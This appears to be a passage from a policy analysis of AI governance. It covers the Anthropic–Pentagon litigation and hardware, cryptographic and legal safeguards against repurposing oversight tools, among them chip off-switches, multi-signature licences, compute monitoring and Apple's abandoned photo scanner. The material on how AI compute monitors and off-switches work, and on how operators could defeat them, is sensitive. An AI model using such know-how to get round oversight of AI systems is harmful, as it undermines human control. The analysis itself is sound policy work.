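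On the First Amendment claim, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, since he apparently would not have made the designation if Anthropic had accepted the term. But a supplier that refuses a term normally just loses the contract. Michael's memo objects to both Anthropic's terms and its statements in the press, so it is hard to know whether a company that refused quietly would have been treated the same way.

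The rulings partly concern different acts. The California court considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. The wider campaign could therefore have been unlawful punishment while the narrower exclusion was within the Pentagon's powers. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

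The appeals ruling could affect many other companies because the majority held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. It had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but considered them irrelevant. Under this interpretation, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks may be manipulating the product to "deny" its use. This could cover training models to refuse help with biological weapons, a standard safety measure at every leading AI company. An agency head must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority applied that limit leniently, accepting that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

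Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", it should mean something similarly deceptive, so an honest, open contract restriction would not qualify. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues instead that the Pentagon needs certainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

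### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that the Pentagon skipped the advance notice Congress required. The majority had considered any such error harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond, and the Pentagon confirmed its decision in June.

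Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the congressional record pointed to a different kind of threat. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians have also urged the court to rehear the case.

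The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts despite Anthropic's victory in California.

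### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

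Neither commitment limits political use. A safety team works for the company, and an auditor can check only what its instructions cover. An auditor required to look for undisclosed political instructions in system prompts might catch another edit like Grok's, but one required to report on a company's willingness to serve the government could make political control easier. The standards could still ban political demands by officials, but a voluntary accord would give a company little to enforce in court. Officials could also still use purchasing decisions and supply-chain designations against a company that objected.

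### Whether safety oversight has become coercion

Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, thinks the Trump administration has already changed what safety means. In *From oversight to coercion*, an article for The Conversation, he argues that authoritarian governments often control technology without direct censorship, by discrediting protections for the public as ideology and rewarding companies that drop them. Safety then comes to mean that the state can control the system.

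The events of February fit this argument well. Hegseth demanded the removal of two limits on surveillance and weapons, Trump called the company that kept them "woke", and a federal judge found unlawful retaliation. Gregory is right that the 2025 order did not change what companies may do with their own products.

Some of Gregory's other evidence is weaker. The order's examples concern race and gender in a model's answers, and its text doesn't mention surveillance or weapons, so it did little directly to discredit limits on either. He includes the loss of Microsoft's ethics unit and OpenAI's Superalignment team in the same pattern, but Microsoft cut its unit in 2023 and OpenAI dissolved its team in 2024, both before Trump returned to office. He also calls Anthropic's limits "built-in safeguards", but Judge Lin found that the two limits in the Pentagon's terms existed only in the contract and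 that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Gregory compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by dropping its protections whatever its rival does, though both would prefer that neither did. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, which shows how strong the incentive is. But the comparison holds only for companies that value the protections. Two companies that cared only about revenue could both drop them and compete for the same contracts as before, and the harm would fall on the public. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can resist the incentive, at least when it has other customers. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included its own "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to staff.

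Gregory concludes that safety regulations become tools of coercion in authoritarian regimes. The American evidence supports a narrower claim. The "woke AI" order is a purchasing rule about ideology, and the designation used laws written to prevent sabotage of government systems. The administration didn't need a safety test, an audit or a licence to punish Anthropic. If Lin's account of its motives is correct, officials repurposed a security power against a critic, but they didn't misuse AI safety oversight. The episode still makes the proposed power to block training look riskier, because an administration with the same motives could stop a company's next model as well as cancel its contracts.

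## Technical features that resist repurposing

A court ruling or a company's promise may not outlast a change of government, so some engineers try to build limits into the technology itself, so that whoever runs a safety mechanism lacks the data or the keys to misuse it. Such limits often work against a careless operator, who means no harm but might leak records or give the police more than they asked for. But a hostile operator can rewrite the software, and a government can order an honest company to do the same. Assessing any such feature therefore means asking what it prevents, which operators it works against, and whether the operator can later switch it off.

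### Hiding who signed a picture

The certificate in a C2PA record can link a photographer's pictures to each other, and sometimes to her. Paquin, who works at Microsoft, compares four ways of signing pictures that reduce this risk.

The photographer could make her own certificate instead of getting one from an authority. No issuer would then know her name, but all her pictures would carry the same certificate, and nobody would vouch for her. Paquin thinks this suits an anonymous artist like Banksy, who wants people to recognise the work as his. It wouldn't help a photographer who needs to show that she works for a news agency.

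With one-use certificates, an authority issues a new certificate for each picture, so viewers can't tell that two pictures came from the same camera. The authority can still recognise every certificate it issued.

With unlinkable signatures, the authority signs one credential that lists facts about the photographer, such as her employer. For each picture, she uses the credential to create a new proof that reveals only the facts she chooses. The authority can't match the proof to her credential.

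The fourth method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The camera signs the picture with an ordinary certificate. Before publication, software replaces the signature with a proof that a valid signature from a trusted authority exists and that nobody has altered the picture since. The certificate's serial number and public key stay hidden.

| Method | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Does it work with the current C2PA standard? |
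|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly, because today's checking software can't read the proof |

Paquin has built prototypes of the last two methods. In one of his examples, a news agency wants to confirm that a picture came from one of its photographers without being able to find out which one. A government could order the agency to name the photographer, but the agency wouldn't know. Smaller groups get less protection, so an agency with two photographers in a city can't hide either of them very well.

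Google already uses one-use certificates on its Pixel 10 phones. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that Google's servers check that a request comes from a genuine phone and app, but don't ask for a user account. The phone can also create its own time stamps, so it doesn't have to contact a server when someone takes a picture. Lynch and Hanna say that neither Google nor anyone else can use the records to link a user's pictures.

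That assurance is stronger against viewers than against Google. The design leaves out the account, but Google also relies on a policy of not logging IP addresses and similar information when it issues certificates. If a court ordered Google to start logging, earlier certificates would still be safe if Google really had kept no records, but it might be able to trace later ones to a network address and from there to a person. A zero-knowledge proof would hold up better, because the published picture wouldn't show which certificate the camera had used, but whoever writes the signing software could remove the proof in an update. A photographer would be safer if she ran open-source software on her own computer and could refuse the update.

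### Checking a customer without a name

The same cryptography could let a cloud company check a customer against a sanctions list without learning who the customer is. A bank or public registry would verify the customer's identity and sign a credential containing an official number. The customer would then prove to the cloud company that the credential is genuine and that its number is not on the list.

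One way to let customers prove they aren't on a list is to sort it and have its publisher sign each pair of neighbouring entries. Suppose the list contains the numbers 1040, 2210 and 3875, and the number in the customer's credential is 2933. The customer proves that this number lies between two signed neighbours, here 2210 and 3875, without revealing any of the three. The cloud company learns only that the customer isn't on the list.

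An AI company that didn't demand its customers' names wouldn't build up the identity files that American police could probably obtain without a warrant. It couldn't leak the names through carelessness or search its old records for critics. But it could start demanding names from new customers whenever it liked, or whenever a government told it to.

The proof also does not protect people whom officials have wrongly put on the list. If a government adds an exiled journalist, her proof fails and the company turns her away, perhaps without any employee seeing her name. An employee who saw it might have asked why it was on the list.

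Names on sanctions lists are harder to match than official numbers because they include aliases and different spellings. A company controlled by a sanctioned person may have its own official number that isn't on the list. The customer's bank card and IP address might reveal the identity that the proof was meant to hide. Paquin's prototype shows that people can prove selected facts from a credential, but no major cloud company appears to offer such a check to people who rent AI chips.

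### Learning less about chips and training runs

A location check can also report less than it measures. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that existing timing schemes, including Nvidia's, report only whether a chip is inside the authorised region and leave enforcement to an exporter, regulator or inspector. This separation leaves time for someone to notice a mistake. However, the paper proposes building enforcement into the chip, which would remove this delay.

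In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest a more private version. The chip itself would contact the trusted server, possibly without identifying itself, and time the reply. It would then sign a statement that it was in an allowed area. The server's operator would learn nothing more precise and could not selectively refuse to answer one owner's chip. As Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, the operator could still refuse every chip that didn't identify itself.

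Yes-or-no answers about a chip's location protect its owner only if the operator can't keep changing the question. Suppose a chip is somewhere in a country of 500,000 square kilometres, and the operator asks whether it is in the northern half, then the western half of that, and so on. Each answer halves the area, so ten answers would narrow it to about 490 square kilometres. Timing usually locates a chip only to the level of a country, according to Petrie and colleagues, but it can be much more precise if the server is very close to the chip. To resist this kind of questioning, a chip would need a list of permitted regions that the operator couldn't edit alone.

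*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how someone could prove a statement about their location and reveal nothing else, and mentions export controls on chips as a possible use. The device answers as if it were in every permitted place at once, and encrypts its replies so that the servers can't tell which answer is real. The main version needs quantum communication, because several cheats working together can fool any non-quantum timing scheme unless further assumptions are made. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the servers follow the protocol, so it protects against operators who are curious about the results but not against operators who break the protocol.

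Inspectors can also collect less data by taking samples. Avellar proposes asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing and officials request *k* of them, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a tenth of a large stock of chips has disappeared, 30 random checks will reveal the loss about 96 per cent of the time, without anyone tracking the other chips. But officials would need a central registry of owners to choose from, which is itself a form of surveillance.

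The simplest way for a cloud company to protect the privacy of training runs is to keep only the total chip-hours on each customer's bill and discard the detailed logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring through billing records as already deployable. Keeping only totals stops a careless company from leaking a history of what each customer did, but a hostile company could start keeping the logs again without the customer noticing.

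Petrie and colleagues want the hardware itself to total the computation used in training. A small security processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and issue signed receipts for the chip's work. Other processors would combine the receipts into a statement such as "this model was trained with fewer than *X* operations", without revealing the exact number. This is still a proposal. The wider problem is how to show that chips aren't taking part in a large training run while revealing little else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this problem as underexplored.

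*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre without changing its chips. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to an auditor. The auditor could later pick some hashes at random and require the data centre to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the auditor. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would catch at least one about 96 per cent of the time.

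The data centre protects itself from a hostile auditor with a passive splitter, which copies the light in the cable that leads to the auditor. The data centre can therefore see every bit the auditor receives and confirm that the auditor gets only hashes. The auditor can't switch off this copying with a software update. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the device, but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

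This design has a serious drawback for users. The data centre must keep the full data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, because it may have to produce them later. For a chatbot, those data include users' questions and the chatbot's answers. A foreign inspector would see less than in an ordinary audit, but the data centre's own government could find years of conversations in one place that the company might otherwise have deleted.

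### Private proofs about models

Zero-knowledge proofs can also verify claims about AI models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes research systems that prove that a particular model produced an answer, that each step of training used the declared data, or that training followed a privacy method. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a way to prove a model's claimed score on a set of test texts without revealing its weights.

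Cryptographic proofs could protect users against hidden political edits to an AI system. If xAI had published a cryptographic fingerprint of Grok's weights and system prompt, and attached a proof to every answer showing that those weights and that prompt produced it, users could have detected the unannounced instruction about South Africa at once. The company could still have published a slanted prompt and proved that Grok was using it.

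The main obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. Proving that a number lies between two others takes little, but a large model performs a huge number of operations for every word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found the extra computing "enormous" in early 2025 and added that the proofs did not hide a model's architecture. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs for a model's answers. It judged the computing required for the most advanced models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, though researchers have demonstrated the method on small models.

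A cheaper alternative is confidential computing, in which a chip shields code and data even from the machine's owner and signs a statement about what it ran. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature. According to Petrie and colleagues, researchers have used existing systems to build a prototype that tests a secret model with secret questions and reveals only the result. A regulator could therefore check a model without getting a copy, but everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Ansari points out that attackers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors, and thinks the technology needs more research before regulators can rely on it for AI chips.

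Neither technique limits what a government may ask for. A confidential chip could certify that a model passed Russia's values test as reliably as it could certify that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. The developer's secrets would be safe in both cases, but users of the model that passed Russia's test would still get a censored model.

### Hardware that needs several signatures

Engineers could divide an operator's power instead of hiding information from the operator. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could jointly set the rules for AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, specifies that the rules should change only with approval from enough members of a group named in advance. A single government that wanted to block a company's model would then need support from others.

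A group can use its signatures either to start a chip or to stop it. An owner can block a "stop" message by disconnecting the chip, so a reliable off-switch has to depend on licences that expire. If *n* governments can sign licences and a chip needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop it. With five governments, any one of them could shut the chip down if all five had to sign, but all five would have to refuse if one signature were enough.

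If a chip needs every signer's approval to run, any one signer can block a dangerous training run, but can also cut off an unpopular chip owner. A designer could address both risks by requiring many signatures for the largest runs and only one for ordinary work.

Petrie and colleagues propose a further protection, which they compare to a bill of rights. Chips would always allow some kinds of computing, even if every licence expired. These could include work on clusters too small to be dangerous, and approved models with their safeguards in place. A newspaper with a few chips could keep using them without anyone's permission. But if governments can't remove these rights, they also can't reliably fix a mistake in them. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, for example, its approval would still be valid.

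Requiring several signatures also offers little protection if the signers aren't independent. If a ministry, a regulator and a state-owned company hold the three keys, one president may control all of them. The group of signers could also change, because the design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lets an update alter the rules for approving later updates. A majority could therefore vote to exclude the minority from all later votes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says signed rules could give states a lasting voice, but notes that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without these controls.

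These features do not exist yet. Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as "speculative", with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when one signatory doesn't reply. A detailed circuit design exists for off-switches spread across a chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100's transistors. But Ansari cites an estimate that such governance features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be four more years before enough chips had them. An off-switch controlled by one government would be simpler to build than one controlled by several, so it might well come first.

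### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple tried to combine several of these protections in a system it announced in August 2021. The system would have found known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service (Apple, 2021).

Under Apple's proposed system, child safety organisations would supply hashes of known abuse images. Unlike the hashes in C2PA records, these would stay the same when someone resized or cropped a picture. The user's phone would compare each photo with an encrypted list before uploading it, and attach an encrypted result that the phone couldn't read. Apple's servers could open the results only after an account passed a threshold of about 30 matches. Apple could then see low-resolution copies of the matching photos and nothing about the others. It would run a second check with a different hash, and an employee would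 look at the copies before reporting anyone.

The threshold of 30 matches protected very well against flagging accounts by accident. Apple found three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photos. It assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to stay below one in a trillion. At the assumed error rate, a user with five million photos would expect five false matches. If the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be about one in 35 trillion.

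A threshold doesn't protect anyone if a government changes the list, so Apple added a rule that an image would count only if organisations in at least two jurisdictions, not controlled by the same government, had submitted it. If American officials had secretly added a protest poster to an American list, it would not have counted unless another country's list contained it too. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that Apple announced this rule and the threshold of 30 only after critics attacked the original plan.

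Fourteen security researchers concluded in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that the planned system was unsafe, though they praised Apple for publishing its design and using some of the best engineers in the field. They pointed out that governments can cooperate, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. The rule also depended on Apple's willingness to enforce it. The company had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Under similar pressure, it could lower the threshold or scan photos that users had never uploaded.

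Apple had answered some of these objections in advance. It would install the same list on every device worldwide, so it couldn't give one country's users a different one. It would publish a fingerprint of the list, which users could compare with the one on their phones, and let outside auditors confirm that the list came only from the child safety organisations. If someone slipped a political image into the list, Apple's reviewers would see that it wasn't child abuse and wouldn't report the user. Apple also promised to refuse any government's request to add other material.

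The worldwide list of hashes was the strongest of these protections, because Apple couldn't have changed it for one country without leaving evidence on millions of phones. The audit was weaker, since auditors would see where the hashes came from but not what the pictures showed. The reviewers worked for Apple and would have had to obey the law wherever they were. All the protections were part of software that Apple could update, so they restrained Apple only as long as it chose to keep them.

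The critics' worry has a precedent in Green Dam, a program that China ordered computer makers to install in 2009. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but according to *Bugs in our Pockets*, it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them. Green Dam was political control presented as safety from the beginning, so it shows what scanning software can do, but not that Apple's system would have been repurposed.

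In December 2022, Apple dropped its plan to scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter the following August, Apple (2023) said it could not build the system without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". The company asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity. Two years earlier, it had answered that question by offering audits and human review. Apple also had a commercial reason to change its mind, because it sells its phones partly on privacy.

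Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) found no design for scanning private devices that would substantially help the police without seriously endangering law-abiding people. Their conclusion is persuasive because the software searches everyone and has to keep its list of targeted material secret. It doesn't fully apply to chips in data centres, where the owners are few, the rules could be public, and engineers could inspect the hardware.

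### What survives a hostile operator

Apple's threshold, Google's no-logging policy, and a cloud company's decision to keep only totals protect against accidents, leaks and curious employees, but a hostile operator can switch them off. Such an operator can also get around a limit of yes-or-no location answers if it writes the questions.

Collecting less data is safer, because a new government can't seize records that don't exist. This protects past users if the operator later turns hostile, but not future ones. Unlinkable signatures and zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger protection, because the issuer can't identify a signer even with complete records, as long as users control the software that makes the proofs. A passive splitter on a cable would also resist repurposing, as would hardware that needs signatures from governments independent of one another. No camera maker or chipmaker is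 known to sell any of these stronger protections yet.

Even the strongest features can't stop a government from banning the protected system and requiring another. But they can force the government to do so openly, with a new law or new equipment, and at greater expense. *Bugs in our Pockets* argues that expense is a protection. An American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, so the police had to choose their targets, whereas scanning software can search everyone cheaply.

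These protections also hinder people with legitimate reasons to investigate. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) advises websites that check provenance to update their lists of trusted signers after security incidents. Suppose a thief extracts the key from one camera and uses it to sign fake pictures of a massacre. If the signatures show the certificate, the websites can stop trusting that camera. If a zero-knowledge proof hides the certificate, nobody can tell from the pictures which one to withdraw, and the websites may have to distrust every camera from the same maker, including those of honest photographers.

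A cloud company that never learned a hacker's name can't give it to the police after an attack on a hospital. If it keeps only usage totals, it may know that someone used 10,000 chip-hours but not whether they trained a translation program or a model for designing pathogens. Designers could require customers to leave an encrypted copy of their name that several independent parties could open only by acting together. This would make investigation possible again, but it would also recreate the record that the system was meant to avoid, and a government could pressure the people who hold the keys.

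Apple's decision to drop its plan to detect child abuse images in iCloud left abused children worse off. Sarah Gardner, who heads the child safety group Heat Initiative, wrote to the company that the plan had been expected to remove millions of abuse images and videos. She argued that detecting them also protects privacy, because the victims never agreed to have them stored or shared.

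## Legal and institutional features that resist repurposing

Apple could have removed the protections in its photo scanner with a software update. A law is usually slower to change, and it binds an operator who would rather ignore it. But a law works only if somebody notices a breach, has the right to challenge it and finds a judge or legislature willing to act. Recent American and European cases, most of them unrelated to AI, show how often one of these conditions is missing.

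### Closed purposes and bans on sharing

A statute can list the purposes a mechanism may serve and forbid all others. In 2021 the European Union exempted messaging, webmail and internet telephone companies from part of its privacy law so that they could look for child sexual abuse in private messages. The regulation's "sole objective" was to let them detect the abuse, report it and remove the material. Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* lists the same three uses. Russia's website blacklist, by contrast, also covered any other content that a court had ruled illegal.

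A legislature can add to a closed list, but it has to do so in public. Quiet breaches are harder to deal with. *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?*, from the digital rights network EDRi, raises the concern that people whose messages a company scans can't see what else the company does with them. Unless an inspector has access to the company's systems, outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping to the list.

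A law can also forbid the holder of data to share it. Under American tax law, returns and the information in them "shall be confidential", with exceptions. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses under President Nixon, Congress attached strict conditions to sharing tax data with other agencies. In July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing requests from the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people suspected of living in the country illegally.

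The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode. Software could then approve requests that nobody had examined. The IRS had handed over 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy. A federal appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the administration's complaint that this hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court."

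The ban therefore worked, but only after the IRS had shared some records. These covered fewer than 4 per cent of the people ICE might have asked about, but a court can't undo what immigration officers have already learned. The case also needed challengers with standing to sue. Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the court accepted their standing and found that the arrangement "likely" broke the law, a tentative finding because the order was preliminary. It helped that Congress had specified what a request must contain, because a judge can check whether an address is missing much more easily than whether an agency has respected confidentiality in general.

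### Court approval and expiry dates

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from communications companies, required court approval and had an expiry date. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that officials wrote the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data, and a special court approved those rules for up to a year. The court could demand changes but didn't approve each target, whereas an older part of the act requires it to find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

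Annual approval leaves a lot of room for misuse between reviews. A court opinion made public in 2023 described FBI searches of Section 702 data for 133 people arrested around the time of the George Floyd protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI said its staff had misunderstood the rules, which it then tightened. Whatever the motive, staff had used a foreign intelligence tool on people involved in domestic politics, and the public learned of the protest searches about three years later. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (Goitein 2026) argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections for too long.

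In March 2026 the European Parliament backed amendments to tighten approval for message scanning by requiring a judicial authority to authorise scanning aimed at particular targets, according to CyberInsider's *EU votes to block extension of rules allowing private message scanning*. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* adds that members also wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Talks with national governments failed. Parliament then voted 311 to 228 against simply extending the exemption that allowed scanning, so the exemption expired after 3 April.

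Scanning may have continued after the exemption expired, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would keep taking voluntary measures (apd.cat, *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages*, 2026). In July Parliament used a rare procedure to revive the exemption, adding an exception for encryption that pleased neither side (Stan, *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, 2026). The exemption now lasts until 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The deadline gave critics a chance to bargain for limits, which they would not have had under a permanent law. It also left companies that were looking for abused children without a clear legal basis for more than three months.

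In April 2026, Congress postponed the expiry of Section 702 by six weeks, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports. The House then failed to agree on another extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Collection continued because a separate clause provides that any existing order "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration of such order". According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours reform, the court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March. The agencies could therefore continue collecting until March 2027, nine months after the law lapsed.

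The clause has a sensible purpose, because a missed vote shouldn't halt the investigation of a terrorist plot, but a month or two would be enough for that. Another possible way around the deadline is an executive order, which two Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to draft "if necessary" to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill.

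### Publication, appeals and separate custody

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send their reasons for removing posts to a "publicly accessible machine-readable database". Researchers can then count removals by company and subject. No such database exists for chatbots' refusals, though a provider could publish its refusal rules and any government orders behind them. Publication doesn't reveal the full extent of blocking when the operator also blocks things not on the published list, as Russia does.

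Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people whose rights are violated to "an effective remedy before a national authority". The owners of the blocked Russian news sites didn't get one. They won at the European Court of Human Rights after six years, and Russia left the convention two years later. Keeping a site online while an appeal is pending puts the burden of delay on the government rather than the publisher. Some threats can't wait for a hearing, so a law might allow an emergency order that lapses within days unless a judge confirms it.

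If someone other than the rule-makers holds the data, they have a chance to object. Under Section 702, companies hold the messages and can challenge a government demand before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. But the court can overrule a company and hold it in contempt if it still refuses. In 2008, the court ruled that a company had to obey a demand made under a predecessor of Section 702, even though that law had since expired.

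The IRS agreed to share its records with ICE even though the two agencies were separate. Both answer to the president. Keeping records in a separate body protects them much better when different people appoint and dismiss the heads of the two bodies.

### What civil society achieved in the C2PA standard

Technical standards also affect how easily someone can repurpose a mechanism, but companies write many of them without a legislature. WITNESS joined C2PA when the coalition formed in 2021, and *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes what WITNESS accomplished there.

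WITNESS helped write the coalition's Guiding Principles, which call for protecting privacy and reviewing the specifications for possible abuse. In later arguments about technical features, WITNESS could point to a principle that Microsoft, Adobe and the other members had already accepted, and didn't have to persuade them again that human rights mattered. WITNESS also pushed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs. The task force held consultations in cities including Nairobi, Bogotá and Bangkok, and its assessment then listed 38 possible harms and suggested responses to each.

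WITNESS had much less influence over what manufacturers do with the standard. Much of the privacy advice is in guidance documents that nobody has to follow. The user experience guidance, for instance, recommends giving creators effective control over personal information. That control could have protected the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario, whose software attached her name to every file. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory warned that companies could even cite such documents as proof that they had dealt with a problem. They thought it was too early to tell whether the coalition would give the 38 harms priority over commercial interests.

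C2PA's certification programme, launched in June 2025, doesn't fill this gap. It checks that products are secure and work together, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) says the programme would at first rely on companies' own declarations. WITNESS asked for an independent body that could act against products that meet the specifications but violate human rights, possibly by having their certificates revoked. That body was still only a concept in June 2025.

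Such a body would need safeguards, because the power to revoke a camera app's certificate could also be used against an app that dissidents rely on. WITNESS wants the body to be independent of C2PA, the certification authorities and the companies, with a public charter and a right of appeal.

This account comes from a participant that has an interest in showing its work mattered, though the participant is frank about the limits. The account is good evidence that an outside group can shape a standard's principles and get the standard's dangers written down. WITNESS had unusual advantages, including years of expertise and a place in a new coalition whose rules weren't yet fixed. An organisation joining an established standards body today would probably achieve less.

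### Ball and Hackemann's remedies

Ball and Hackemann propose independent tests for political suppression, disclosure to auditors, competition among models, and greater awareness among users and researchers. They accept that these measures can reduce the misuse of alignment methods but not eliminate it. Some would work much better than others against a government that controls the courts or bans competing models.

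Existing censorship tests mostly cover narrow subjects, such as China or historical figures, and tests of political bias tend to place models on one country's left–right scale. Ball and Hackemann want tests that cover the whole world, measure authoritarian leanings too, and change as politics changes. Outsiders can run these tests without the provider's cooperation, so a government can't stop them by controlling its own courts. It can still make testing harder by requiring a local phone number to open an account, or keep the results out of its press. A provider could also train its model on the published questions, and a censor could use them to find forbidden answers that still get through.

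Disclosure works best where auditors are free to criticise. Ball and Hackemann want companies to reveal their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and suggest that certification could help a company compete. But a government that licenses the auditors could use their reports to find and close gaps in its censorship. Russia's draft rules would give a state-funded institute unlimited access to models that seek official status. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that nobody yet has an answer when the state itself is the malicious actor, which is partly why they want tests that don't depend on disclosure.

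Competition is a good remedy for a private owner's bias, because someone who distrusts Grok can use another chatbot. Switching does little to escape state bias in China, because every chatbot registered there has to satisfy the same regulator. Having more models helps only if different authorities control them, and a government can prevent that by banning foreign models.

Public awareness is the hardest remedy to ban but probably the weakest. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which short lessons helped people recognise misinformation. Noticing an omission is harder because there is no false statement to check. Even someone who knows that a chatbot is censored needs another source to learn what it omits.

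Ball and Hackemann also ask researchers to discuss misuse honestly in their papers. They note that one leading conference accepts a standard sentence on ethical impact in many cases, and that a review of such statements at another conference found most superficial. A sincere statement wouldn't stop a ministry from using a published method, but thinking about misuse might lead the method's inventor to also publish a way to detect such misuse.

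### Open-weight models as a way out

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to trust a provider or win a court case to prevent interference. No provider can read their conversations, suspend their account or change the system prompt. If a government later bans the model, existing copies keep working.

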